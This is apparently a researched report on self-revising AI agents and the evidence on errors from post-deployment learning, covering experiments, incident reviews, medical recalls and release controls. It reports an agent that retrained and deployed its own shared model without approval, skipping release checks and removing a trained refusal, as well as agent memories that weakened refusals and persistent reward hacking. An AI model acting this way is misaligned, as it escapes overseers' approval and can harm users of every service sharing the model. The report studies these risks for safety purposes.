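In the first four rows, no remedy fully returned the agent to its starting level. Instructing the agent to inspect outside software helped most, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the tampered projects. To judge the instruction's practical value, we would also need to know how many harmless projects the agent rejected. The researchers proposed scanning each tool that an agent builds for flaws and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

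In the first row, changing the prompt's wording while keeping the same notes recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost. The coding agent's weakened refusals therefore seem to depend on how the prompt presents a memory as well as on what the memory contains.

A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), included memory and tool tests in a wider assessment of AI risks that covered newer models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reward hacking and unsafe tool reuse persisted at "non-negligible levels", and safety reminders gave "only superficial protection". These results count against the hope that the problem would disappear as models improved, but they are not an independent replication, because the two studies share several researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

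Liu and colleagues also monitored agents that ran on a program named OpenClaw and took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could change their behaviour in response to other agents' posts. The researchers cautiously concluded that this interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". The result is reassuring, and it comes from the setting that most resembles real use, but agents that chat on a social network may have less opportunity to learn harmful habits than agents rewarded for closing sales.

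### An agent that retrained its own model

In all of these experiments, the researchers wanted the agent to revise itself. The security company Irregular tested whether an agent would do so without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) concerns companies that run a downloadable model on their own computers and use it for several jobs at once.

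In the test, one model powered both a coding agent and the application the agent maintained. The model was one of Alibaba's Qwen series, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. No model had seen kelp before, so the application got 0% of the test queries right. The agent was told that users kept reporting wrong answers, and then, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." The instructions did not mention training.

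The agent concluded that the model was at fault, trained it further and deployed it. Because both jobs loaded the same checkpoint, future copies of the agent would also run on the retrained model.

The agent could do this because it had access to the application's code, tools for evaluation and training, the model's weights, and the system that releases new versions. It needed both the weights and the training tools to retrain the model, and it needed the release system to put the new version into use.

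Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application offered an obvious fix. For kelp, one such fix might be to put a manual for the language in the model's context. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Agents had more trouble completing the retraining than proposing it. Irregular describes completion of the full update as "less reliable", but neither its summary nor TechRadar gives a success rate. The experiment therefore shows that agents can retrain a model this way, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a company is to see it happen.

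Retraining was a reasonable way to fix the application, and the agent did not disobey anyone. It produced a new checkpoint, as a developer does in periodic retraining, and its own weights stayed the same while it worked. But no person had approved the new checkpoint or tested it for side effects.

The retraining could have serious side effects. Irregular planted six invented values in the training data, and TechRadar reports that the new model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an e-mail address and a home address. In another test, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the researchers had trained into the model. These changes affected every service that used the model, including ones with no connection to the original complaint.

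Nobody appears to have documented an agent doing this on its own at a real company, though TechRadar reports that Irregular expects similar behaviour in real use as agents improve. A company can greatly reduce the risk by letting its coding agent read the model's weights but not replace them.

### A model that edits its own weights

Irregular's agent used ordinary training tools. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed those tools and had a model change its own weights directly. This is the November preprint that the press covered as a model rewriting itself.

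The model was Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion weights and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In each session, it received its marked answers to 256 practice math problems. It could then read its weights and internal activity, write short programs that altered the weights, and compare the altered version with the original on the same problems. The software blocked all gradient calculations, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

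In the later, more successful set of sessions, the software also tested the final edit on 256 problems that were unavailable during the session. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. It withdrew the edit in five of the first eight sessions and submitted it in three.

The researchers tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points and the third by 0.5. The researchers had decided on the test in advance, and the two larger gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the smallest could be.

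The model may have scored higher because it finished more answers, rather than because it became better at mathematics. Each answer was limited to 16,384 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. Both successful edits were meant to help the model finish within that limit. The table combines the paper's figures for accuracy and unfinished answers. Its last column divides the number of correct answers by the number of finished ones.

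| Version | Ran out of tokens | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The last column hardly changes, so practically all of the gain came from finishing more answers. This is useful because shorter answers also take less compute. A higher token limit might have produced some of the same gain, but it would not have helped with answers that repeated one sentence hundreds of times. The edit from session 8 was also very simple. It added 0.5 to one group of settings in all 48 layers of one type, which, according to the model's own explanation, makes those layers discard earlier text faster.

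Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that added random noise to some of its layers, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. The version with 4 billion weights also badly damaged its own performance in testing, but it withdrew its edits at the end. The smallest, with 2 billion, never made an edit, and at one point described itself as a text model with no weights to change.

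Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The evidence suggests this, but each of the smaller models had only one complete self-editing session, and none got the extra test on unseen problems that accompanied the largest gains. In the earlier set-up, which was more similar across model sizes, the 27B model gained just 1.1 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting part of one layer with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the damaged layer and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged version. Because the undamaged model did all the diagnosis and repair, this is closer to a healthy robot fixing its broken twin than to a broken robot fixing itself, the comparison the researchers make. A model that had broken its own weights might be unable to reason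 about the problem at all.

### Eight first steps

The paper's boldest claim is that the model "keeps getting better", with each edit improving on the last and accuracy only rising over eight sessions. The chart of the model in use shows accuracy rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, then to 61.3% and 63.8%, with flat stretches where the model withdrew.

Every session started from the original weights, so the model could not build each improvement on the previous one, although it looks as if it did. When the model submitted an edit, that version replaced the previous one in the chart but did not become the starting point for the next session. The sessions differed only in the random seed that affected the model's choices. Fan and colleagues describe this design in a caption and an appendix, but a reader of the abstract could easily miss it.

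The line therefore rises because of the order in which the results came. Three separate results can come in six orders, only one of which rises throughout, so the same three edits had a one in six chance of producing this pattern. In reverse order, the chart would have shown a model that jumped to 63.8% and then got steadily worse. The experiment was in effect eight attempts at a first step, two of which clearly succeeded.

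A second step might or might not have helped, because the two successful edits addressed the same weakness and their gains might not add up. Even if every answer finished and was as accurate as those that already do, this kind of repair would raise the score only to about 86%. The real limit is probably lower, because unfinished answers tend to be for harder problems.

### What runaway self-improvement would need

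The fear of runaway self-improvement depends on whether gains make further gains easier. Suppose a system's first revision improves it by 10 units on some scale of ability, and each later revision is worth r times the one before. If r is 0.8, the gains shrink and their total can never exceed

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50.

If r is 1.2, ten revisions add about 260 units, and the total grows without limit as long as r stays above 1. Both systems improve themselves, and they look identical after one revision. Researchers need to measure at least two revisions in a row to estimate r, and Fan's team measured only the first.

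A loop that ran away in practice would need several things to work together.

| Requirement | Closest result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a useful change to itself | A coding agent's rise from 17% to 53%; the 6.6-point gain from edited weights | Independent replication of the weight edits |
| It puts the change into service | Irregular's agent, which replaced its own model | A known success rate, or a case outside a test |
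| It can tell good changes from bad ones | The 27B model, which withdrew from five of eight sessions | Checks on safety as well as accuracy |
| Each version is better at improving itself than the last | Programs that let an agent rewrite the part that does the improving | A long series of growing gains |
| Nothing outside the system stops it | None of these experiments tested this | Its own supply of computing power, and no person able to intervene |

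Proponents can point out that the first three rows were mostly speculation a few years ago. Fan and colleagues argue that if self-editing appears only in larger models, still stronger ones may be better at it, and an improved model can edit itself again. Editing also takes little compute, since the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor. The argument is stronger for coding agents, because getting better at programming improves the skill they need to revise their own code.

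A sceptic has the better case on the fourth row. Many self-improving agents have contained a part that could not improve. The coding agent that reached 53% rewrote its program, but the language model inside stayed the same and presumably limited how much the program could improve. *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves*, a newsletter article, describes the same difficulty with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its procedure for making improvements was largely fixed, and it had trouble improving itself in fields other than programming. Researchers at Meta responded with Hyperagents, in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure. This removes one obstacle, but the agent could also make the procedure worse.

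Testing is another obstacle. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Today's systems rely on tests, which work best for mathematics and code because a computer can mark the answers. Nobody has a comparable test for good judgement in running a company or choosing a research question. The 9B model is an example of how badly a system can go wrong when it designs a poor test for itself. However, an error that large would also end the loop, because a model that scores zero can't plan its next edit.

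A gradual loss of safety seems more likely. An agent might accept any change that raises its task score, including some that slightly weaken its refusals. AFlow did roughly this in 20 rounds, with no explosion in ability and no step that looked dangerous to a person reading the workflow. Even a readable change can have unknown effects on safety. Anyone can understand "add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers", but the mathematics problems that showed its benefit could not show whether it also changed how the model responds to dangerous requests. Fan and colleagues themselves recommend that people check the safety of every version a system makes of itself and approve it before anyone uses it.

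Researchers could at least test the growth question directly by starting a ninth session from the weights that session eight produced, then a tenth from the ninth, and checking whether the gains grow, shrink or turn into losses. Fan's team lists further rounds of this kind as future work.

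## How often changes after deployment cause errors

Experiments on self-revising agents show what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong in products that people use. No published figure appears to answer that question. To calculate one, a researcher would need to fill in

rate = errors caused by learning / (learning systems × years in use).

Suppose an inspector spends a year following 200 shops whose stock-ordering software updates itself, and finds 30 serious errors. Engineers trace 12 to typing mistakes in a price list, nine to server failures, six to sudden changes in demand and three to an update that made the software worse. Updates therefore caused 1.5 errors per 100 systems that year. An inspector who didn't trace the causes would report 15 per 100. To decide whether to switch the learning off, the shops would also need the error count from similar shops with fixed software,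 where changes in demand might have caused 20 errors instead of six.

Very little data exists on how often changes after deployment cause errors in real systems. Nobody seems to have counted the systems that learn in use, and it isn't obvious how to count them, since Thunderbird's junk filter, for example, learns separately on each computer. Some companies and regulators count errors, and a few also investigate the causes, but none of the large collections sorts errors by whether the system had learned something harmful.

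Training on users' reactions clearly caused three well-documented faults in live products: GPT-4o's flattery, and the broken tool calls and needless questions of Cursor's Composer. All three came from retraining in batches. Tay might be a fourth case, but Microsoft never explained enough to tell. These cases can't be turned into an error rate because the total number of systems is unknown, so the best available evidence is indirect.

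### Ninety-six outages at Google

The most useful study of a system that keeps learning is *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020). Drawing on almost 15 years of experience, two Google engineers reviewed the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest continuous training pipelines. Such a pipeline is a chain of programs that repeatedly collects data, trains a model on it and puts the result into service. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, meaning that its work is spread across many computers.

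*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes were an error in a scheduling program or data from several sources that was combined incorrectly. The remaining 36 failures, or 37.5%, were directly related to machine learning.

McGlohon, another Google engineer, describes the same review differently in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*: 30% of the failures were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". Thirty per cent of 96 is about 29, not the 36 in the other account. Both accounts attribute a minority of the failures to machine learning, but they may draw the line in different places, since a failure can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it.

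Bad learning probably caused fewer than 36 of the outages, because some failures specific to machine learning can also occur in a model that has stopped learning. Huyen's examples include poor training settings and rare cases that a model handles badly. Neither account includes a count of how often the model learned the wrong thing from live data.

However, some of the 60 ordinary failures may have happened only because the system kept learning. If a scheduler fails to start tonight's training run, a continuously trained model misses an update, which can't happen to a model that finished training last year. According to McGlohon, an outage without safeguards leaves users with no new models or bad ones, the predictions get worse, and people eventually lose trust. For a system like this, an interruption to learning may be a more common danger than learning the wrong thing. Huyen also notes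 that machine learning can cause an ordinary failure indirectly, for example when its heavy use of computing power makes a server crash more often.

Ninety-six outages in about 15 years is roughly six a year, but this is not an error rate, because it counts only breakdowns that somebody noticed and recorded. A model can run on schedule while its predictions slowly get worse, and the review would include that decline only if somebody treated it as an outage. The review also covers only one system, at a company with unusually experienced engineers.

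Other accounts by practitioners are similar, though they come partly from the same people. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, writes that once models are stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, scarce resources or incorrect settings. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* describes most problems in large systems as "basic, not subtle". A book that Underwood co-wrote for O'Reilly lists the most common failures of training pipelines, including missing data, software bugs and broken hardware. All of them also occur in data pipelines without machine learning. But the book warns that models can also fail silently for reasons that don't apply to ordinary pipelines, such as a gap in the training data.

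### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Huyen expected ordinary software failures to become a smaller share of the total as tools improved. A newer and much larger review does not show this decline, although it covers a different kind of system. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. The services included Azure OpenAI, through which other companies use the GPT models.

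The researchers began with hundreds of thousands of incident records, then read a smaller set of high-severity incidents that had a full explanation of the cause. Two researchers labelled the incidents separately and agreed almost perfectly.

| Root cause | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A faulty graphics processor makes a model produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than users need |
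| Code | 21.5% | A program ignores an error and leaves an invalid model in service |
| Use by customers | 14.1% | A customer's badly prepared queries overload the processors |
| Operating mistakes | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

None of the five categories covers models that learned something harmful from their users. This is only weak evidence that such learning is safe, because these services run fixed GPT models, except for versions that customers deliberately fine-tune.

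The study is better evidence about how people may misread a fault. In 10.7% of the incidents, the main symptom was a drop in the quality of the model's responses. A user who saw this might easily conclude that the model had learned bad habits, but the researchers traced every incident to one of the causes in the table.

Such faults are also hard to catch automatically. People rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues note that users often report the invalid answers. The AI incidents took about 72% longer to fix on average.

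Microsoft did not let the researchers publish the number of incidents, but they report that it was nearly ten times as high after the release of GPT-4 as in the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute the rise to the models' popularity. Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how much use grew. If use grew twentyfold while incidents grew tenfold, the rate would have halved.

The selection of cases also makes the table more informative about sudden breakdowns than about drift. A slow decline in quality would rarely count as a high-severity incident, and engineers might never write a detailed explanation of it.

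### What the 91% figure counts

A fixed model avoids the problems of continuous training, but it can become less accurate over time. Huyen retells an executive's story about a company that paid consultants to build a model to predict how many of each grocery item to order. The model worked well at first, but a year later its predictions were too high for some items, which expired, and too low for others. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until the model became so inaccurate that the company could no longer use it.

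Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied this kind of ageing systematically. They combined four common types of model with 32 datasets, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, the program picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested that model at a random later date, with no further training in between. The researchers then calculated

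relative error = average squared error at the later date / average squared error at training.

A value of 1 means that the model has not aged. The measure squares the errors, so if a model's predictions of patients' waiting times used to be off by a typical 10 minutes, a value of 2 means that they are now off by about 14 minutes (10 × √2).

The researchers observed degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs, or about 116 of 128. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others failed abruptly after working well for a long time. In some cases, the typical error hardly changed, but the spread between good and bad predictions widened. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate.

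People often repeat the 91% as though it described AI products in general. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) does this in its title, although the article explains that the figure comes from an experiment. NannyML's business is monitoring deployed models, so it benefits if readers worry about models degrading.

The figure comes from a narrow set of tasks. Of the 32 datasets, 15 covered flight delays at American airports, 11 covered share prices, four covered hospital waiting times and two covered the weather in Basel. Results for similar airports or shares probably resemble one another, so the 128 pairs provide less evidence than 128 independent tests would. The paper doesn't state how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded.

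A fixed model's average error can grow only if something about the data has changed, so Vela and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that ageing is a different phenomenon from data drift, with its true causes in the models. They excluded datasets in which the outcome changed abruptly, but slower changes could remain. A random forest, one of their four types of model, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so one trained on a period when a share cost between $50 and $100 can never predict a price of $150. The experiment does show that the same changes reduce some models' accuracy much more than others'.

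Some apparent drift comes from human error rather than changes in the outside world, such as when someone fills in missing values incorrectly or deploys the wrong version of a model. Huyen reports that the technology chief of a monitoring company estimated that such errors caused 80% of the drifts his service detected. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a company should look for bugs before it retrains a model.

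### Medical models that age

Medical models have the best-documented long-term performance, and they can become less accurate in a way that AUC, the usual accuracy measure, doesn't detect. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of kidney injury for one group of patients and 10% for another. Treatment improves, and the actual risks fall to 10% and 5%. The model still ranks the patients correctly, so its AUC stays the same, but every risk it reports is twice as high as it should be. Statisticians call this a loss of calibration. In this simple case, the hospital could correct it by halving the model's outputs, without retraining.

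In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published a study of fixed models that predicted acute kidney injury, using records from American veterans' hospitals from 2003 to 2012. The models ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the beginning, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Random forests and neural networks kept their calibration better than the regression models that hospitals had traditionally used.

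A model can also get worse at ranking patients by risk. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the medical news site STAT, used hospital records to build replicas of commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One replica's AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Guessing would score 0.5, so the replica had become almost useless. This was the most striking decline among several models, and a replica may not deteriorate exactly as the commercial product would.

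A hospital's patients can change, and so can its record-keeping. In October 2015, for example, American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. A model that relied on the old codes would have lost some of its information overnight, even if the patients' health had not changed.

### Fixed and updated models compared

Ageing studies measure how models perform without updates, but a company also needs to know whether updating would improve the results. Graeme Hickey and colleagues studied this in 2013 using records of more than 300,000 heart operations in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011. They compared four ways of predicting deaths in hospital: never updating the model, refitting it periodically, refitting it on a moving window of recent operations, and letting its weights change continuously.

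The risk of death fell steadily over the decade, even for patients with the same recorded risk factors, so a model that never changed overestimated the risk by a growing amount. The effects of some risk factors also changed, while others stayed fairly stable, so lowering all the predictions by the same proportion would have corrected only part of the error. These tests replayed old records, so no feedback loop could arise.

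Under other conditions, updating can be worse than doing nothing, as in the simulated hospital loops and the *RDumb* tests on distorted photographs.

Cursor came closest to a live test when it compared new and old versions of Composer among its users. The comparisons showed small improvements in the average user's experience but did not measure how often an update caused a serious error. No one appears to have run fixed, periodically retrained and continuously updated versions side by side in the same live service and counted the errors of each.

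### Recalls of medical devices

Medicine is also one of the few fields where a public authority collects reports of faulty products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. According to MedTech Dive, the study covered 950 devices authorised through November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. The most common causes of the recalls were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function.

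The letter distinguishes between pairings of a recall number with a device, distinct recall numbers, and distinct events. One event can include several recall numbers that arise from the same issue. A single fault in software shared by several scanners could therefore add several entries to the largest count. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

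About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls fit better with faults already present at release than with ageing as the main cause, since ageing should lead to relatively few recalls in the first year and more later. However, many of the devices were new when the study ended and had not had time for a late recall, which makes the early share look larger.

Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, similarly found that, among 903 devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. They also estimated that the risk of recall was 3.33 times as high for devices that people had used incorrectly. The plausible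 range was 0.97 to 10.71, so incorrect use may have made no difference.

Neither study is known to have found a device that went wrong because it had learned in use, but there may have been hardly any such devices to find. The FDA wrote in 2019 that the machine-learning software it had cleared so far had typically been locked before sale, and Vela and colleagues write that healthcare has generally avoided automatic retraining because of its risks. If all 950 devices were fixed, the 6.3% would cover only fixed models and the equipment around them, and no recall rate could be calculated for devices that learn.

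Recalls also leave out many smaller problems. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) therefore studied adverse event reports, which manufacturers and hospitals send to the FDA when a device may have caused harm or malfunctioned. They looked at reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess the devices' safety. Its categories suit a broken pump or a burnt patient better than a model that has become less accurate for some patients. A hospital may not realise it has anything to report, because a doctor can't tell from one wrong prediction whether the model has changed.

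### What AI incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents cover many more kinds of product, but they rely mostly on what outsiders can see. The AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news reports, lists the chatbot Tay as incident 6. Readers can learn what Tay posted from such an entry, but not whether its weights had changed.

Existing labels don't separate incidents caused by learning after deployment from those with other causes. MIT's AI Risk Repository, for example, classifies risks by whether they arise before or after deployment, but almost every incident that reaches a newspaper happens after deployment, including those caused by fixed models. No public database appears to routinely record whether a system's weights, memory or tools had changed since its last test.

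Early explanations can also be wrong. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts looked like learning from users until xAI gave a different explanation. Underwood points out that many incidents are "detected first in public" because model quality is so hard to monitor. The first people to describe a fault therefore often can't inspect the system.

### Chatbots that seem to get worse

Chatbot users regularly complain that a model has become lazier or less intelligent. Tech Brew (2025) mentions such anecdotes about ChatGPT and Claude and notes that a 2023 preprint from Stanford and Berkeley found significant changes in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed.

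In that preprint, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of each model. In the most widely quoted result, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model could therefore get nearly everything right or wrong by giving the same answer almost every time, without checking any of the numbers.

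| Habit | All numbers are prime | Half the numbers are prime |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "not prime" | 0% | 50% |

A model that switched from one habit to the other would seem to have lost an ability it never had. In a later version of the paper, which included numbers that were not prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. This suggests that the March version had some real skill at the task as the researchers posed it, and that the June version was close to guessing. The researchers thought the drop was partly because the June version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step.

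In a second result, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. This happened because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test treated those marks as part of the program. The code itself had not necessarily become worse, but the change would still have broken the product of any company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly.

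The study documents a change between two fixed models, the March and June versions, which OpenAI had released separately under the same name. Neither was learning from its users during the test. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood explain why a customer can struggle to notice such a replacement. The system called "GPT-4o" at 16:18 may not be the same as the one at 18:16, because the provider may have changed the model, the hidden instructions or the safety controls.

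Sometimes the model hasn't changed either. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the model:

- Software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This began with 0.8% of the model's requests on 5 August. After a routine change in how the company distributed requests, it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
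- An incorrect setting on some servers made the model occasionally choose very unlikely words, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A change to the code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The model could then miss the most likely word.

None of these faults involved learning from users. Anthropic said that it never reduces a model's quality because of high demand. Its explanation of the faults is detailed and technically plausible, but it comes from the company whose product failed.

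The faults were hard to find because they affected different users at different times. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, while others noticed nothing. The company's usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to look at the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

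To a user, any of these changes could look as if the chatbot had learned something bad. Some complaints may have even simpler causes. People may try harder tasks as they get used to a model, or get several bad answers in a row by chance.

### The evidence side by side

The table lists the main sources of evidence. Their counts can't be added up or compared directly, because some are counts of outages and others are of predictions, recalled products or individual faults.

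| Source | System | Count | Causes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papasian and Underwood | One continuously trained pipeline at Google | 96 outages in about 15 years | 60 not directly related to machine learning | One system; likely to miss slow declines |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's generative AI services | Withheld | Infrastructure, settings, code, customers and staff | Only severe incidents with a documented cause |
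| Vela and colleagues | Fixed models in simulated use | Degradation in 91% of 128 pairs | Changing data and the choice of model | Mostly flight delays and share prices |
| *AI Gone Astray* | Replicas of models that predict sepsis | One AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 | Technical and clinical changes | The steepest decline of several; not the real products |
| *JAMA Health Forum* letter, reported by MedTech Dive | AI medical devices, probably almost all fixed | 60 of 950 devices recalled | Mainly measurement errors and delay or loss of function | Does not isolate learning in use |
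| Stanford and Berkeley preprint | March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Two versions of each model | New releases by OpenAI | A few tasks, some of them poorly designed |
| Anthropic | Claude | Three faults | Routing, settings and a compiler bug | The company's own account |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Models retrained on users' reactions | Three faults | Rewards that failed to capture what users needed | The companies' own accounts; no total for comparison |

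Documented failures of fixed models, and of the software around them, far outnumber those caused by learning. This would be true even if learning systems were much more dangerous, as long as there were few of them or investigators rarely identified learning as the cause.

### Why missing reports don't prove a low rate

The public hears of an error caused by learning only if somebody notices it, traces it to something the system learned and publishes the finding. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 50%, 20% and 10%. Only 1% of errors would become public (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), and if 100 such errors occurred in a year, there would be a 37% chance that the public heard of none of them (0.99^100).

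These percentages are invented, but the 50% may be close to the real figure. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the machine-learning practitioners said they did not monitor how their models performed in use. Companies that don't monitor their models can't report a decline in performance, and those that find one have little commercial reason to publish it.

Errors in learning systems are also harder to investigate. With a fixed model, an engineer can check a complaint by running the same input through the same weights. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, the version that made a mistake on Monday could be four or five versions out of date by Tuesday. Unless the company saved every checkpoint, or the state of the system's memory at the time, engineers may be unable to reproduce the error. Investigators are then likely to record the cause as unknown or blame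 something they can still examine.

A lack of reported errors is even less informative when few systems are observed. If an inspector watched ten learning systems for a year and saw no serious errors, each system's true chance of having one could still be as high as 26% a year, because at that rate all ten would go a year without one about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1%, the inspector would need to watch about 300 systems for a year without seeing a serious error.

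The lack of reports doesn't show that the rate is high either. Millions of spam filters and recommendation programs have adapted to their users for years, and if they often failed dramatically, somebody would probably have noticed. Their quieter failures are much easier to miss. A company could measure those by keeping a random group of users on an unchanged version, and could publish the serious errors in both groups with the number of users and the cause of each error.

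## How companies and regulators control updates

Keeping some users on an old version is one of several ways to catch a bad update before it reaches everyone. Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible pneumonia. Its first version finds 90% of cases. A year later, its engineers train a second version on 50,000 new X-rays the company has collected.

### From new data to release

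The engineers first check the data for duplicate images, missing labels and any hospital that has suddenly stopped sending X-rays. These checks catch careless or broken data, but not data that are correct yet misleading, such as the records of patients who recovered because the first version warned their doctors. Similar checks on a chatbot's training data would miss the harmless examples that weaken its refusals.

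The engineers also have to keep test cases separate from the training data. If two of a patient's three X-rays went into training, the new version might recognise the patient's ribs in the third and give the right answer without recognising pneumonia. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on planned updates to medical AI, recommends that test cases generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.

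The engineers then test the new version on these held-out cases. A large loss of accuracy will show up, but a small one may not. With 400 pneumonia cases in the test and a true detection rate of 90%, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 88% or 92%. Measuring it to within half a point would take almost 14,000 pneumonia cases. Running both versions on the same X-rays gives a more precise comparison, but no number of cases helps with a quality that the test doesn't measure. OpenAI approved its flattering GPT-4o without a test for flattery, and Cursor's automatic release tests have the same limitation.

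Next, the company can run the new version silently beside the old one. Both read every X-ray, but doctors see only the old version's answers. If the two agree on 9,700 out of 10,000 X-rays, radiologists need to review only the other 300 to see which version is right more often. A silent trial also reveals crashes, slow responses and trouble with a new type of scanner. It misses errors that both versions make and can't show how doctors will react to the new version's answers.

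In a gradual release, the company switches on the new version for 1% of hospitals, then 10%, then the rest. If doctors in the first group start to ignore the system's alerts, the company can stop the release before the other 99% are affected. Rare faults can still get through. If a fault affects one X-ray in 5,000 and the first hospitals take 2,000 X-rays, there is a 67% chance that it won't appear, and if it does, somebody still has to recognise it.

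Monitoring continues after the full release and compares the software's answers with later diagnoses. It can catch data drift that began after the tests ended, but only once those diagnoses arrive. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe a blood test for cancer by the company GRAIL. The study of that test checked its results against whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. With that delay, a company could release several more updates before it learned that the first had made the test worse.

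If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the company can roll back to the old checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Rollback prevents further harm from the new weights, but it doesn't correct the diagnoses doctors have already made. The records from that period will also influence the next training run unless engineers remove them. Rolling back can also bring back faults the update had fixed.

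These steps protect users only if every new version must go through them. An AI agent with access to its own weights and to the release system, like the one in Irregular's test, can skip them all.

### Memory that release tests don't see

Release tests usually use a fresh copy of a system that has not yet written any notes. Suppose a company tests one AI agent and sells it to 10,000 customers, and each copy keeps its own memory. A month later, the company is running 10,000 different systems and has tested none of them in their current state.

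A check on the weights can't detect a change in behavior caused by an agent's notes. The coding agent whose own notes weakened its refusals would have passed such a check both before and after the change. Rolling back the weights wouldn't have helped either, since the restored version would read the same notes.

The company could treat the memory as part of the version. It would save dated copies of the notes, run its safety tests with a sample of customers' real notes (if they agreed), and restore notes and weights together. It would also have to repeat the tests after release, because the notes change every day. No one appears to have published evidence of how well this works in a large commercial product.

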